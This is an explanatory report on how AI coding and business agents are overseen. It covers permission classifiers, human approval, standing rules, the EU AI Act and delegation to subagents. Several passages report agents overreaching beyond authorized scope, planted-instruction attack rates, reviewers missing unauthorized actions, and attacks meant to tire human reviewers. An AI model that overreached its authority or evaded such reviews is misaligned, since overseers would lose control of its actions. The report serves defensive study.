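Later tests used more cases, but these were easier or more artificial. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89% of these commands, far more than the testers did. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

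Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. Most of the difference came from the models, since with no reviewer, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex's reviewer prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but auto mode had hardly any left to prevent, so it is hard to tell from these results which reviewer is better.

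### Tests with ambiguous requests

The first independent test of auto mode gave much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, delete old files or remove branches. The user's aim is clear in each request, but the wording is deliberately vague about which items the agent may touch or how risky the action is. An answer key lists the permitted items.

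The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond the permitted items. This was partly because 36.8% of all the actions were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones.

Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the tests used different kinds of work. But if the invoice agent's overeager calls were as hard to judge as those in AmPermBench, a reviewer that missed 81% of them would let one through in about every six runs, which is barely better than no review.

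*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) repeated the test with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The reviewers were not significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than an authorized one. These rates do not rank the products fairly, because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions, and Codex's agent proposed 84 out-of-scope actions while Claude Code's proposed only 24.

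Stronger reviewing models did not solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more with them. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which the product treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, Claude Code's false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

The main cause was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, such as a rule that the user could delete only their own files. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request to specify the environment, owner and part of the software the agent was limited to, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

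| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions missed: original request | With scope stated | Authorized actions blocked: original request | With scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's miss rate for the original requests is 67% here and 54% above because the reviewer's verdicts varied. The reviewer judged the same 24 actions in three rounds and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

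The added sentence helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. When the agents redid all the tasks with it, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, but a real user's instructions may not be. AmPermBench also contains more unclear requests than tempting shortcuts of the kind that led agents to overreach in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

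A stated scope is useful only if the reviewer can tell whether an action falls within it. Yang and colleagues also tested nine models with a common procedure. When a command cancelled a job by number, the reviewing models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations even with the scope stated, because the number did not show whose job it was. Giving them the tool results reduced the miss rate to 4%. Anthropic withholds tool results from its classifier to protect it from planted instructions, but its August update supplies selected facts, such as whether a destination for code is public or private.

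### How products combine rules and review

Codex combines fixed rules, approval settings and a sandbox enforced by the operating system, as Yan describes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Codex's automatic reviewer, unlike Claude Code's, reads shortened tool results and can look things up without changing anything. It rates how well the user has authorized an action and how risky the action is.

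The risk rating can override the authorization rating. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests with the scope stated, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions low on authorization. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible. A company that wants an agent to stay within its authority even when a breach would do little harm needs a rule that blocks any action rated low on authorization.

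Claude Code applies fixed rules before the classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, rules to refuse an action or ask a person still apply in auto mode. By default, the classifier treats only the agent's working folder and the project's linked remote repositories as trusted, and a company using Claude Code has to list any other systems it trusts. The classifier should never approve certain actions, including sending secrets outside, even at the user's request.

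According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, engineers at the self-driving technology company Nuro ban the most dangerous commands outright, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, and leave the classifier to judge the rest.

The invoice company could divide the work in the same way. A rule engine would enforce the fixed limits in the agent's envelope, and a second model would review deletions from the ledger. The company would give the second model the invoice numbers and delivery notes, and instruct it to treat an entry as a duplicate only if another entry has the same supplier, invoice number and amount. Large payments would still go to a clerk. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems rather than leave them to auto mode.

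## Human approval and interruption

The invoice company sends its large payments to a clerk, and it chose the £5,000 limit assuming that the clerk catches 80% of wrong payments. In tests, people supervising AI agents have done far worse. How well they do depends partly on how many requests they have already approved and what each request shows.

### Four kinds of oversight

People can approve every action, approve only at chosen points, watch the agent and interrupt it if needed, or audit its work afterwards. These methods differ most in what happens when nobody is paying attention.

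| Kind of oversight | In an invoice run | If the clerk does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A clerk approves all 200 calls | The agent stops at its first call |
| Approving at chosen points | A clerk approves payments above £5,000 | Those payments wait, and the rest go ahead |
| Watching, with the power to interrupt | A clerk follows the log and can stop the run | The agent continues |
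| Auditing afterwards | A clerk checks a sample of last week's payments | Mistakes stay in place |

An approval step can also let a person change the action before it runs. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents service offers both a simple confirmation and a "return of control", in which the person can change the action's details or add information.

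Most people who work with agents combine several kinds of oversight. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Practitioners set limits in advance, watched the agent work and reviewed the results. How closely they checked an action depended on its consequences, their trust in the agent and time pressure. A clerk in a hurry may therefore check a risky payment less carefully than a safe one they have time to review.

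### Why more prompts can mean less protection

The problem is older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined factories and other plants where a machine did the routine work and a person watched for faults. Even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive to a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Operators also lose the skills they need to take over, because they no longer practise them. A review three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

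A reliable agent makes the clerk's job harder in the same way. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong and the clerk reviews 50 a day, a wrong one appears about once every 20 working days. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, adds to the problem. Even a clerk who notices that a payment differs from its invoice may assume that the agent had a reason.

Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. It said that so much clicking leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, Anthropic reported an acceptance rate of 97%.

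Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. Suppose 1% of the payments a clerk sees are wrong, and the clerk catches 80% of those and wrongly holds 1% of the good ones. This careful clerk would approve about 98% of payments.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence, because each tester saw one clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it only 13.6% of the time, although they knew they were being evaluated. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee. Anthropic also sells the automatic reviewer that it compared them with. A clerk may do much better, but if the clerk caught only 13.6% of wrong payments, a £2 review would pay for itself only when the unrecoverable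 loss reached about £14,700, rather than £2,500.

Those figures also show when extra prompts reduce protection. Suppose the clerk catches 17% of the dangerous calls among the first 50 requests and 5% of those that come later. If the clerk has to approve all 200 calls in a run, they would catch 8% of the dangerous ones on average. If the harness sends only 50 calls, the clerk catches 17% of the dangerous ones among them and none of the rest. The shorter list therefore protects better only if it contains more than about 47% of the run's dangerous calls. The invoice agent's list probably would, since most of the costly mistakes are payments. A coding agent can do damage with many kinds of command, so a short list might miss too much.

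Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires with each approval request. In the model, a malicious action can get through around the three-hundredth prompt if a guard requests approval constantly, but the reviewer answers carefully when there are only five requests. The paper shows the effects of fatigue under the model's assumptions and does not measure how quickly real reviewers tire.

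Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. One prompt showed a routine-looking command to run a set-up script but not the script's contents.

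Attackers may exploit this too. The Singapore Consensus cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### An experiment with standing rules

One apparent remedy is to have people set rules once, before the agent starts, instead of deciding under pressure. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each of them supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions, from sorting an inbox to travelling to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Participants saw a plain description of each action and used one of three designs:

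- Approval of each action: 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- Review by a model: 44 people decided only on the actions that a model had not allowed. It had allowed eight and passed on ten, including all seven overreach actions.
- Standing rules: 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

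| | Approval of each action | Review by a model | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than review by a model, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants let most required actions go ahead under all three designs.

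The rules protected people poorly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, 199 of the 245 overreach actions in this group led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, bringing the total that ran to 148. Even for private information, where every action that day was overreach, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They could not have known in advance that "never" would block only overreach.

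The next table shows how often participants approved each overreach action when they saw a prompt for it.

| Overreach action | Approval of each action | Review by a model | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
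| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Fatigue is a poor explanation for this pattern. People with standing rules saw fewer prompts than people asked to approve every action, yet they approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% in the other group. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, but the result shows that cutting the number of prompts doesn't by itself make people more careful.

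The gap also can't come only from differences in which prompts people saw. Those most opposed to an action could have chosen "never" and stopped seeing prompts for it, which would raise the approval rate among people who still saw them. But participants with standing rules approved 54% of all their overreach actions by hand, even when the total includes actions they were never asked about.

Yan compared the designs as wholes, so we can't tell which feature of standing rules made the difference. The standing-rules group wrote its own rules, made some decisions before the day began, and judged broad categories as well as single actions. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that the limits were already in place, or the categories were so broad that "ask" was the only sensible choice. The study was also a simulation in which mistakes had no consequences. Yan added people to the standing-rules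 group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among those assigned at random.

Some of the approvals may have been real consent. If the assistant asks to buy $12 travel insurance and the person approves because they want it, they have authorized the purchase, but the study still counts it as overreach because the original task did not include it. Other approvals contradicted what participants had said before the day began. Prompts appeared for 56 actions of a kind the participant had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them.

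Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so an organisation cannot rely on its staff's confidence to judge whether their approvals work. It should forbid outright any action it already knows it never wants the agent to take, as the invoice company does with changes to bank details.

### How people supervise agents at work

Anthropic's February 2026 usage study found that experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often than new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose with experience from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does before it next stops.

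Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. People also interrupt for many reasons. About 32% of interruptions added missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some happened because the user already had enough help. If these shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to add context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

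People were also less involved in complex work. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people oversee long tasks less closely, even though agents are more likely to fail on them.

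Watching can still work well for most actions, since only 0.8% of tool calls in the study appeared irreversible. If a coding agent edits the wrong file, its user can interrupt a minute later and restore the file. But interrupting an agent after it has emailed the wrong customer doesn't undo the email, so this kind of action needs approval first.

The agent can also stop itself. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But only 11% of its stops sought approval or confirmation before acting, while 35% offered a choice between approaches. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user still overreached in 14% of runs, so an agent's own pauses cannot replace approval points in the harness.

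Newer data suggest that people focus on what the agent should do and let it decide how. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Experts got about 12 actions per message and novices about five, so the people best able to spot a mistake also had more actions to check.

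People also seem to judge plans more actively than single actions. According to Anthropic's August figures, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that a plan is a better place to ask for a person's judgment. However, the gap doesn't measure how many harmful actions each kind of approval prevents, since someone may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. Before scheduling any payments, the invoice agent could show the clerk the 50 invoices it intends to pay, with the unusual ones first.

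### The "deployment overhang"

Anthropic's usage study also claims that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests existing models could already have worked for longer. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

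Anthropic also cites METR's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. It acknowledges that this is not directly comparable with the length of a turn, because a time horizon measures human working time. Long turns were also not typical, as the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

The data come from one provider, and the evidence on long turns comes from one product, used overwhelmingly for software. Claude made the classifications, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying conversations. The figures end in early 2026, before the newest models and before Claude Code made automatic review the default. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar arguments. All three companies earn money when people give AI more work.

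A gap between what agents can do and how people use them doesn't mean people are too cautious. A company that cannot accept a 50% failure rate has good reason to give its agent much shorter tasks than the ones it fails half the time, and to interrupt it when a mistake would be expensive. The gap is a reason to test whether a particular limit is too tight, but it doesn't show which limits a company should relax.

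### Making approval meaningful

The invoice agent's envelope already keeps approval requests few. About 8% of invoices, or four in a run of 50, don't match their orders, and the agent asks about those above £500. With an occasional payment above £5,000, the clerk might see five requests per run instead of 200. The agent makes each request before it schedules the payment, when the clerk can still refuse without any loss. The Singapore Consensus finds that major agent platforms now follow a similar pattern, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information, and resumes only after an explicit decision that the system records.

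The request should show the effect of the action, not just the command. A clerk can hardly judge a payment from a supplier number and an amount. A useful request would read: "Pay Harlow Packaging £6,200. The order was for £5,400. This supplier's invoices usually match its orders. You can revoke the payment until Thursday evening." The harness should build this text from the company's records, because a summary by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake or contain wording that an attacker planted in the invoice.

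Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems show whether an action is reversible and let users reject either a single action or the whole approach behind it. If the clerk refuses a payment because the supplier looks suspicious, the agent shouldn't return with a smaller payment to the same supplier. The harness also shouldn't treat a series of approvals as a lasting preference, because the clerk may be tired. Yan suggests that after repeated approvals, the system could propose a narrow rule, such as one for a single recipient, and ask the user to confirm it.

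People also need enough time to refuse. A payment request should stay open until the clerk has had time to find the invoice. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The invoice agent's two-day delay also leaves time to cancel small payments, provided that someone or something checks them before the cut-off.

A person who interrupts an agent also needs time to understand what it was doing. Bainbridge noted that plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over so they could learn what the process was doing. A clerk who stops the invoice agent halfway through a batch has no such preparation, so a manual stop should trigger the same clean-up and list of remaining invoices as an automatic one. The stop control also has to work from wherever the clerk is, because a clerk could otherwise be in the position of Summer Yue, who could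 not stop her agent from her phone.

The company should track how often the clerk overrides the agent and how long each decision takes, to find out whether the clerk's review catches the agent's mistakes. If the clerk approves £6,000 payments in two seconds, the clerk isn't opening the invoices. The override rate is harder to interpret, because a rate near zero could mean that the agent makes few mistakes or that the clerk misses them.

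The company can tell those two cases apart by planting mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest putting known errors into an agent's output and checking whether the reviewer catches them. Real mistakes are too rare to be enough. If the clerk reviews 1,000 mismatched invoices a year and the agent gets 1% wrong, there are only ten real mistakes to learn from. If the company plants 50 more and the clerk catches 40 of those, the catch rate is 80%, with a plausible range of 67% to 89%. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a system whose failure rate had been raised artificially. The company should therefore tell its clerks that some requests are tests, and make sure the harness never pays the test invoices.

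Mitchell and colleagues also recommend choosing reviewers who do not benefit when the agent's work is approved. A manager with a target for paying suppliers on time would be a poor choice to approve the invoice agent's payments.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, human oversight will become a legal requirement for AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. An agent that only pays a company's suppliers probably isn't one of these, but an agent that screens job applicants would usually be. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people who oversee it to:

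- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. Its strictest rule is for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement would be disproportionate.

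Anthropic's usage study argues that laws should not require people to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Yan's results are a partial counterexample, because requiring approval for each action blocked the most overreach. But Yan's participants had only 18 decisions to make, and a clerk with 200 per run might do much worse.

Article 14 does less to ensure that oversight works. A provider could supply a stop button, clear instructions and a warning about automation bias, and the people overseeing the system could still miss most of its errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act makes providers responsible for raising awareness of the bias but doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. It also argues that this duty will be hard to enforce.

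The European Union delayed these obligations in July 2026 through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Under the amendment, a system already in use before those dates is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

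## Passing authority to other agents

An agent can hand parts of its task to other agents, called subagents, and is then their orchestrator. A clerk who approves a request from the invoice agent may therefore not know which agent will carry it out. Coding agents already use subagents to work on several parts of a program at once. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that, outside software, companies still rarely connected agents deliberately.

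Suppose the invoice agent gives five invoices to each of ten subagents. The batch finishes sooner, but the clerk now has ten logs to follow instead of one. If the subagents start subagents of their own, the clerk's instruction passes through more agents before a payment is made, and each agent may leave something out when it restates the task for the next.

In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for flights to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as plain text, without the departure city or cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it books business class from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had filled in a form with a field for each detail, the booking agent would have seen which details were missing and asked for them.

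Limits can disappear in the same way. If the orchestrator writes "pay these five invoices" and omits the rule about invoices that differ from their purchase orders, the subagent doesn't know there is a rule. It is also unlikely to ask, because the orchestrator's message arrives where a user's would, and developers generally don't train models to question a user's authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, compares this to the "zone of indifference" in management theory, the range of orders that staff carry out without thinking. A longer chain can also pass a small misunderstanding on to more agents. The limits therefore have to reach the subagent in a form that other agents can't change when they pass on the task.

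### Authority that can only shrink

The basic rule is that an agent can pass on no more authority than it has. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) writes this as four conditions on the parent, which delegates, and the child, which receives:

permissions(child) ⊆ permissions(parent)

scope(child) ⊆ scope(parent)

budget(child) ≤ remaining budget(parent)

expiry(child) ≤ expiry(parent)

If the invoice agent may pay approved suppliers until 5 p.m. and has £40,000 left for the day, it could let a subagent pay three named suppliers up to £6,000 until noon. It could not let the subagent change bank details or pay suppliers after 5 p.m. A subagent that needs more authority must get a new grant from someone authorized to give it.

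*DelegateGuard* (2026) limits where data may go and how many further handovers are possible. In its example, an orchestrator may send a contract summary only to the user and internal systems. When the orchestrator tries to create a subagent that can also send data to an outside web address, the system refuses the grant before the subagent does anything.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) proves that no agent in a chain can exceed the original grant if every handover obeys the rule and software checks every action against the credential. This is because if C's permissions are a subset of B's, and B's are a subset of A's, then C's are a subset of A's. But the rule sets only a maximum. An orchestrator that gives all its permissions to every subagent satisfies the four conditions above, even if a subagent only has to summarise a document and needs no permission to change anything.

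A signed credential can carry these limits from one agent to the next. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a system in which each agent signs the grant it passes on. When the last agent acts, the verifier works back along the chain and checks that each grant has a valid signature, is narrower than the one it came from, and has not been revoked. One failure invalidates the whole chain, and the verifier never relies on an earlier check.

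Common standards do less than this. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that OAuth, which many websites use to let one service act for a user in another, can record a chain of delegation without narrowing the permissions at each link. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents find and instruct each other, uses signed cards to establish who an agent claims to be, but not how much authority it has received. Wei and Xiong describe an extension, cA2A, whose developers tested narrowing on 5,400 generated chains. Each link took about 0.22 milliseconds to check, so speed is no obstacle. The test doesn't show whether companies would set the right limits, and Wei and Xiong haven't tested their own broader model in practice.

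Small programming errors can also defeat the rule. *Concordat* (2026), a system for connecting agents, subtracts a child agent's budget from its parent's so that they can't both spend the same money. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $1,000 could give a child −$500 and end up with $1,500.

### The confused deputy

Narrowing the authority passed to a second agent doesn't help if that agent already has wide authority of its own. It can become a confused deputy, which is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less. Hardy described this problem in 1988.

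Suppose one subagent only matches invoices, while a separate payment agent has the company's permission to pay any approved supplier. After reading an email that says a bill is overdue, the matching subagent asks the payment agent to send £4,000. The payment goes through because the payment agent's credential is valid, and nobody has widened either agent's permissions. The result would be the same whether the email came from a fraudster or was an honest reminder that the subagent acted on too eagerly.

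To prevent this, the harness should allow the payment only if both agents have authority for it. Reid and colleagues recommend rechecking authority at every sensitive action, because a permission may have changed since the task began. They also describe a variant in which an agent starts a subagent with permissions that the agent itself lacks. The harness should therefore set subagents' permissions itself, regardless of what the orchestrator requests.

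Wei and Xiong give agents permissions only through signed grants, so a sentence such as "the finance director has approved this" in an email cannot extend them. The email can still influence what an agent does within its grant. If the grant covers 40 suppliers, a misleading email may determine which of them the agent pays.

### One counter for ten agents

The invoice agent's envelope limits unapproved payments to each supplier to £5,000 a day. Ten subagents that each keep their own count can together pay one supplier £50,000 a day, with every payment passing its check. The rate limit fails in the same way. If each subagent schedules one payment every three minutes, the ten schedule 50 payments within 15 minutes, before a clerk who needs half an hour can respond.

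The company could divide the limit among the subagents, but £500 each would not cover a typical £2,000 invoice. A shared counter would allow the subagents two such payments in total and refuse the third. The company could also send all of a supplier's invoices to the same subagent, so that no other subagent uses that supplier's limit.

Telling the agents about the limit is not enough. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave teams of three agents a shared budget of 20 commands for a task. All the agents used GPT-6 Sol, and Heng ran each arrangement five times.

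| Arrangement | Runs over budget |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Team that could see the live count | 4 of 5 |
| Harness refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Separate fixed quotas of 14 and 6 | 0 of 5 |

Ordinary teams issued 57 to 72 commands. Showing teams the count reduced the median from 70 to 29, still over the limit. Enforcement did not reduce average progress on the task. The sample is small, but the difference between showing a limit and enforcing it is large. In an earlier attempt, Heng's control made no difference because it counted something other than the commands that mattered.

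A shared counter also has to check and reserve money in a single step. Suppose the subagents have paid a supplier £3,000, and two of them want to pay another £2,000 each. If both read the counter before either updates it, both see room for the payment, and the total reaches £7,000. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) linked this kind of race to 11 entries in a catalogue of problems with agents' spending limits. In Khan's test, agents overspent in all 30 trials when the counter had no lock, and in none of 30 when it was properly locked.

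If a payment request times out, the counter should keep the money reserved until the harness confirms whether the payment went through, as *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) proposes. Otherwise the subagents could spend the same allowance twice.

Separate limits protect less as the number of agents grows. In Mohammadi's simulation of purchasing agents, a thousand agents with separate limits created 48 times the exposure the company could tolerate. If the agents share one total limit instead, a runaway group can use it up and leave nothing for the others. When Mohammadi gave each group a smaller limit within the total, the share of work that an unaffected group could complete rose from 48% to 89%.

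A company can't count on its agents to make different mistakes at different times. Mohammadi also examined test runs in which agents with different tasks read the same malicious instruction. On average, 84% of the agents took the same outside action.

Deletions and messages add up in the same way. Ten subagents that may each delete five ledger entries can delete 50, and ten customer-service agents with a limit of 20 emails each can send 200. A shared limit of 20 emails would still let one customer receive the same apology 20 times, so messages also need a limit per recipient.

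Even a correct total of deletions may not prevent mistakes. Suppose the ledger contains the same delivery twice. One subagent deletes the first entry as a duplicate while another deletes the second. They have made only two deletions, but the ledger no longer records the debt. Before each subagent acts, the harness has to check that what the subagent read is still true. Heng tested this with a simulated phone company by changing a record after an agent had read it. With ordinary checks, the agent acted on the old information in all ten runs. Rechecking the record prevented this in all ten.

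### Permissions that adapt to risk

Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent's permissions should depend on the stakes. For routine work that is easy to undo, an agent could have standing permission, based for example on its safety certificates or reputation. For high-stakes work, it would receive permission only when needed and until the task ends, with a person's approval where appropriate.

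At each handover, the agent would pass on a narrower token, such as one that allows read-only access to a single project folder. Separate permissions would control what access an agent may give to others, since an agent that can do a job well may still be bad at choosing other agents to do it. If an agent's reputation fell suddenly or its behaviour looked suspicious, the system would cancel its active tokens throughout the delegation chain.

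The proposal includes no experiments. Its use of reputation is a weak point because, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can earn a good score by accepting only easy tasks. A clean record on £20 payments would be weak evidence of how it handles £20,000 ones. Many existing systems also lack more basic protection. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live remote servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. About 41% required no authentication, so a narrow credential couldn't limit what an agent did on them.

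Revocation also takes time to reach every agent. If a subagent makes a payment every three minutes using a credential that lasts 15 minutes, and the payment service doesn't check for revocation, the subagent could make five more payments after the company withdraws permission. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore recommends short-lived credentials and live checks for high-risk actions. Actions already in a queue need a check too. Shajari numbers each version of an agent's authority and rejects any action approved under an old version, but has tested this only in simulated trading.

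Stopping the orchestrator may leave its subagents running. Reid and colleagues suggest passing a shutdown down to every subagent, giving each one a time limit in case the signal fails, and capping how many can run at once.

### Agents from different organisations

Reid and colleagues divide systems of agents by who can set the rules:

| Setting | Who sets the rules | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
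| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | The company's own subagents match and pay invoices |
| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on shared rules | Buyers' and suppliers' agents trade on one platform |
| Open environment | No common authority | The invoice agent deals with an unknown agent online |

A company can leave the first setting without deciding to. If a supplier starts using an agent to answer emails, the company's invoice agent is dealing with an agent that the company doesn't control. The company can still limit what its own agent does, but it cannot inspect the supplier's agent or shut it down. The framework lists possible controls for each setting but does not test them, and it leaves the choice to the organisation.

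A data owner may also care who else sees the data. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) proposes that the owner set a ceiling on what another organisation's agent may pass to its subagents. For instance, a supplier could let the invoice agent read its full price list but let subagents see only the totals. The ceiling limits what a subagent can request from the supplier's system, but it cannot stop the invoice agent from pasting the prices into the subagent's instructions.

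### Who answers for a loss

Suppose the company hires a firm whose agent confirms suppliers' bank details. That agent passes one check to a data broker's agent, which wrongly confirms a stranger's account, and the company loses £80,000. Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability should follow the chain of contracts. The company would claim against the verification firm, which could not avoid liability by blaming the broker but could claim against the broker in turn. The amount the company recovers would still depend on the terms of its contract. If those terms capped the firm's liability at £10,000, the company could be left with a loss of £70,000.

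Long chains of delegation make compensation claims slow and uncertain, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person who began the task for new authority. In practice, a company would have to accept that liability on the agent's behalf, and its promise would be worth only as much as it could pay. A spending limit in the agent's payment credential would cap the loss even if nobody paid compensation.

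A claim also needs evidence of what happened. In the same proposal, each agent checks the work of the next one and passes back a signed record. Reid and colleagues warn that the record may be incomplete, or too complicated to show which step was decisive.

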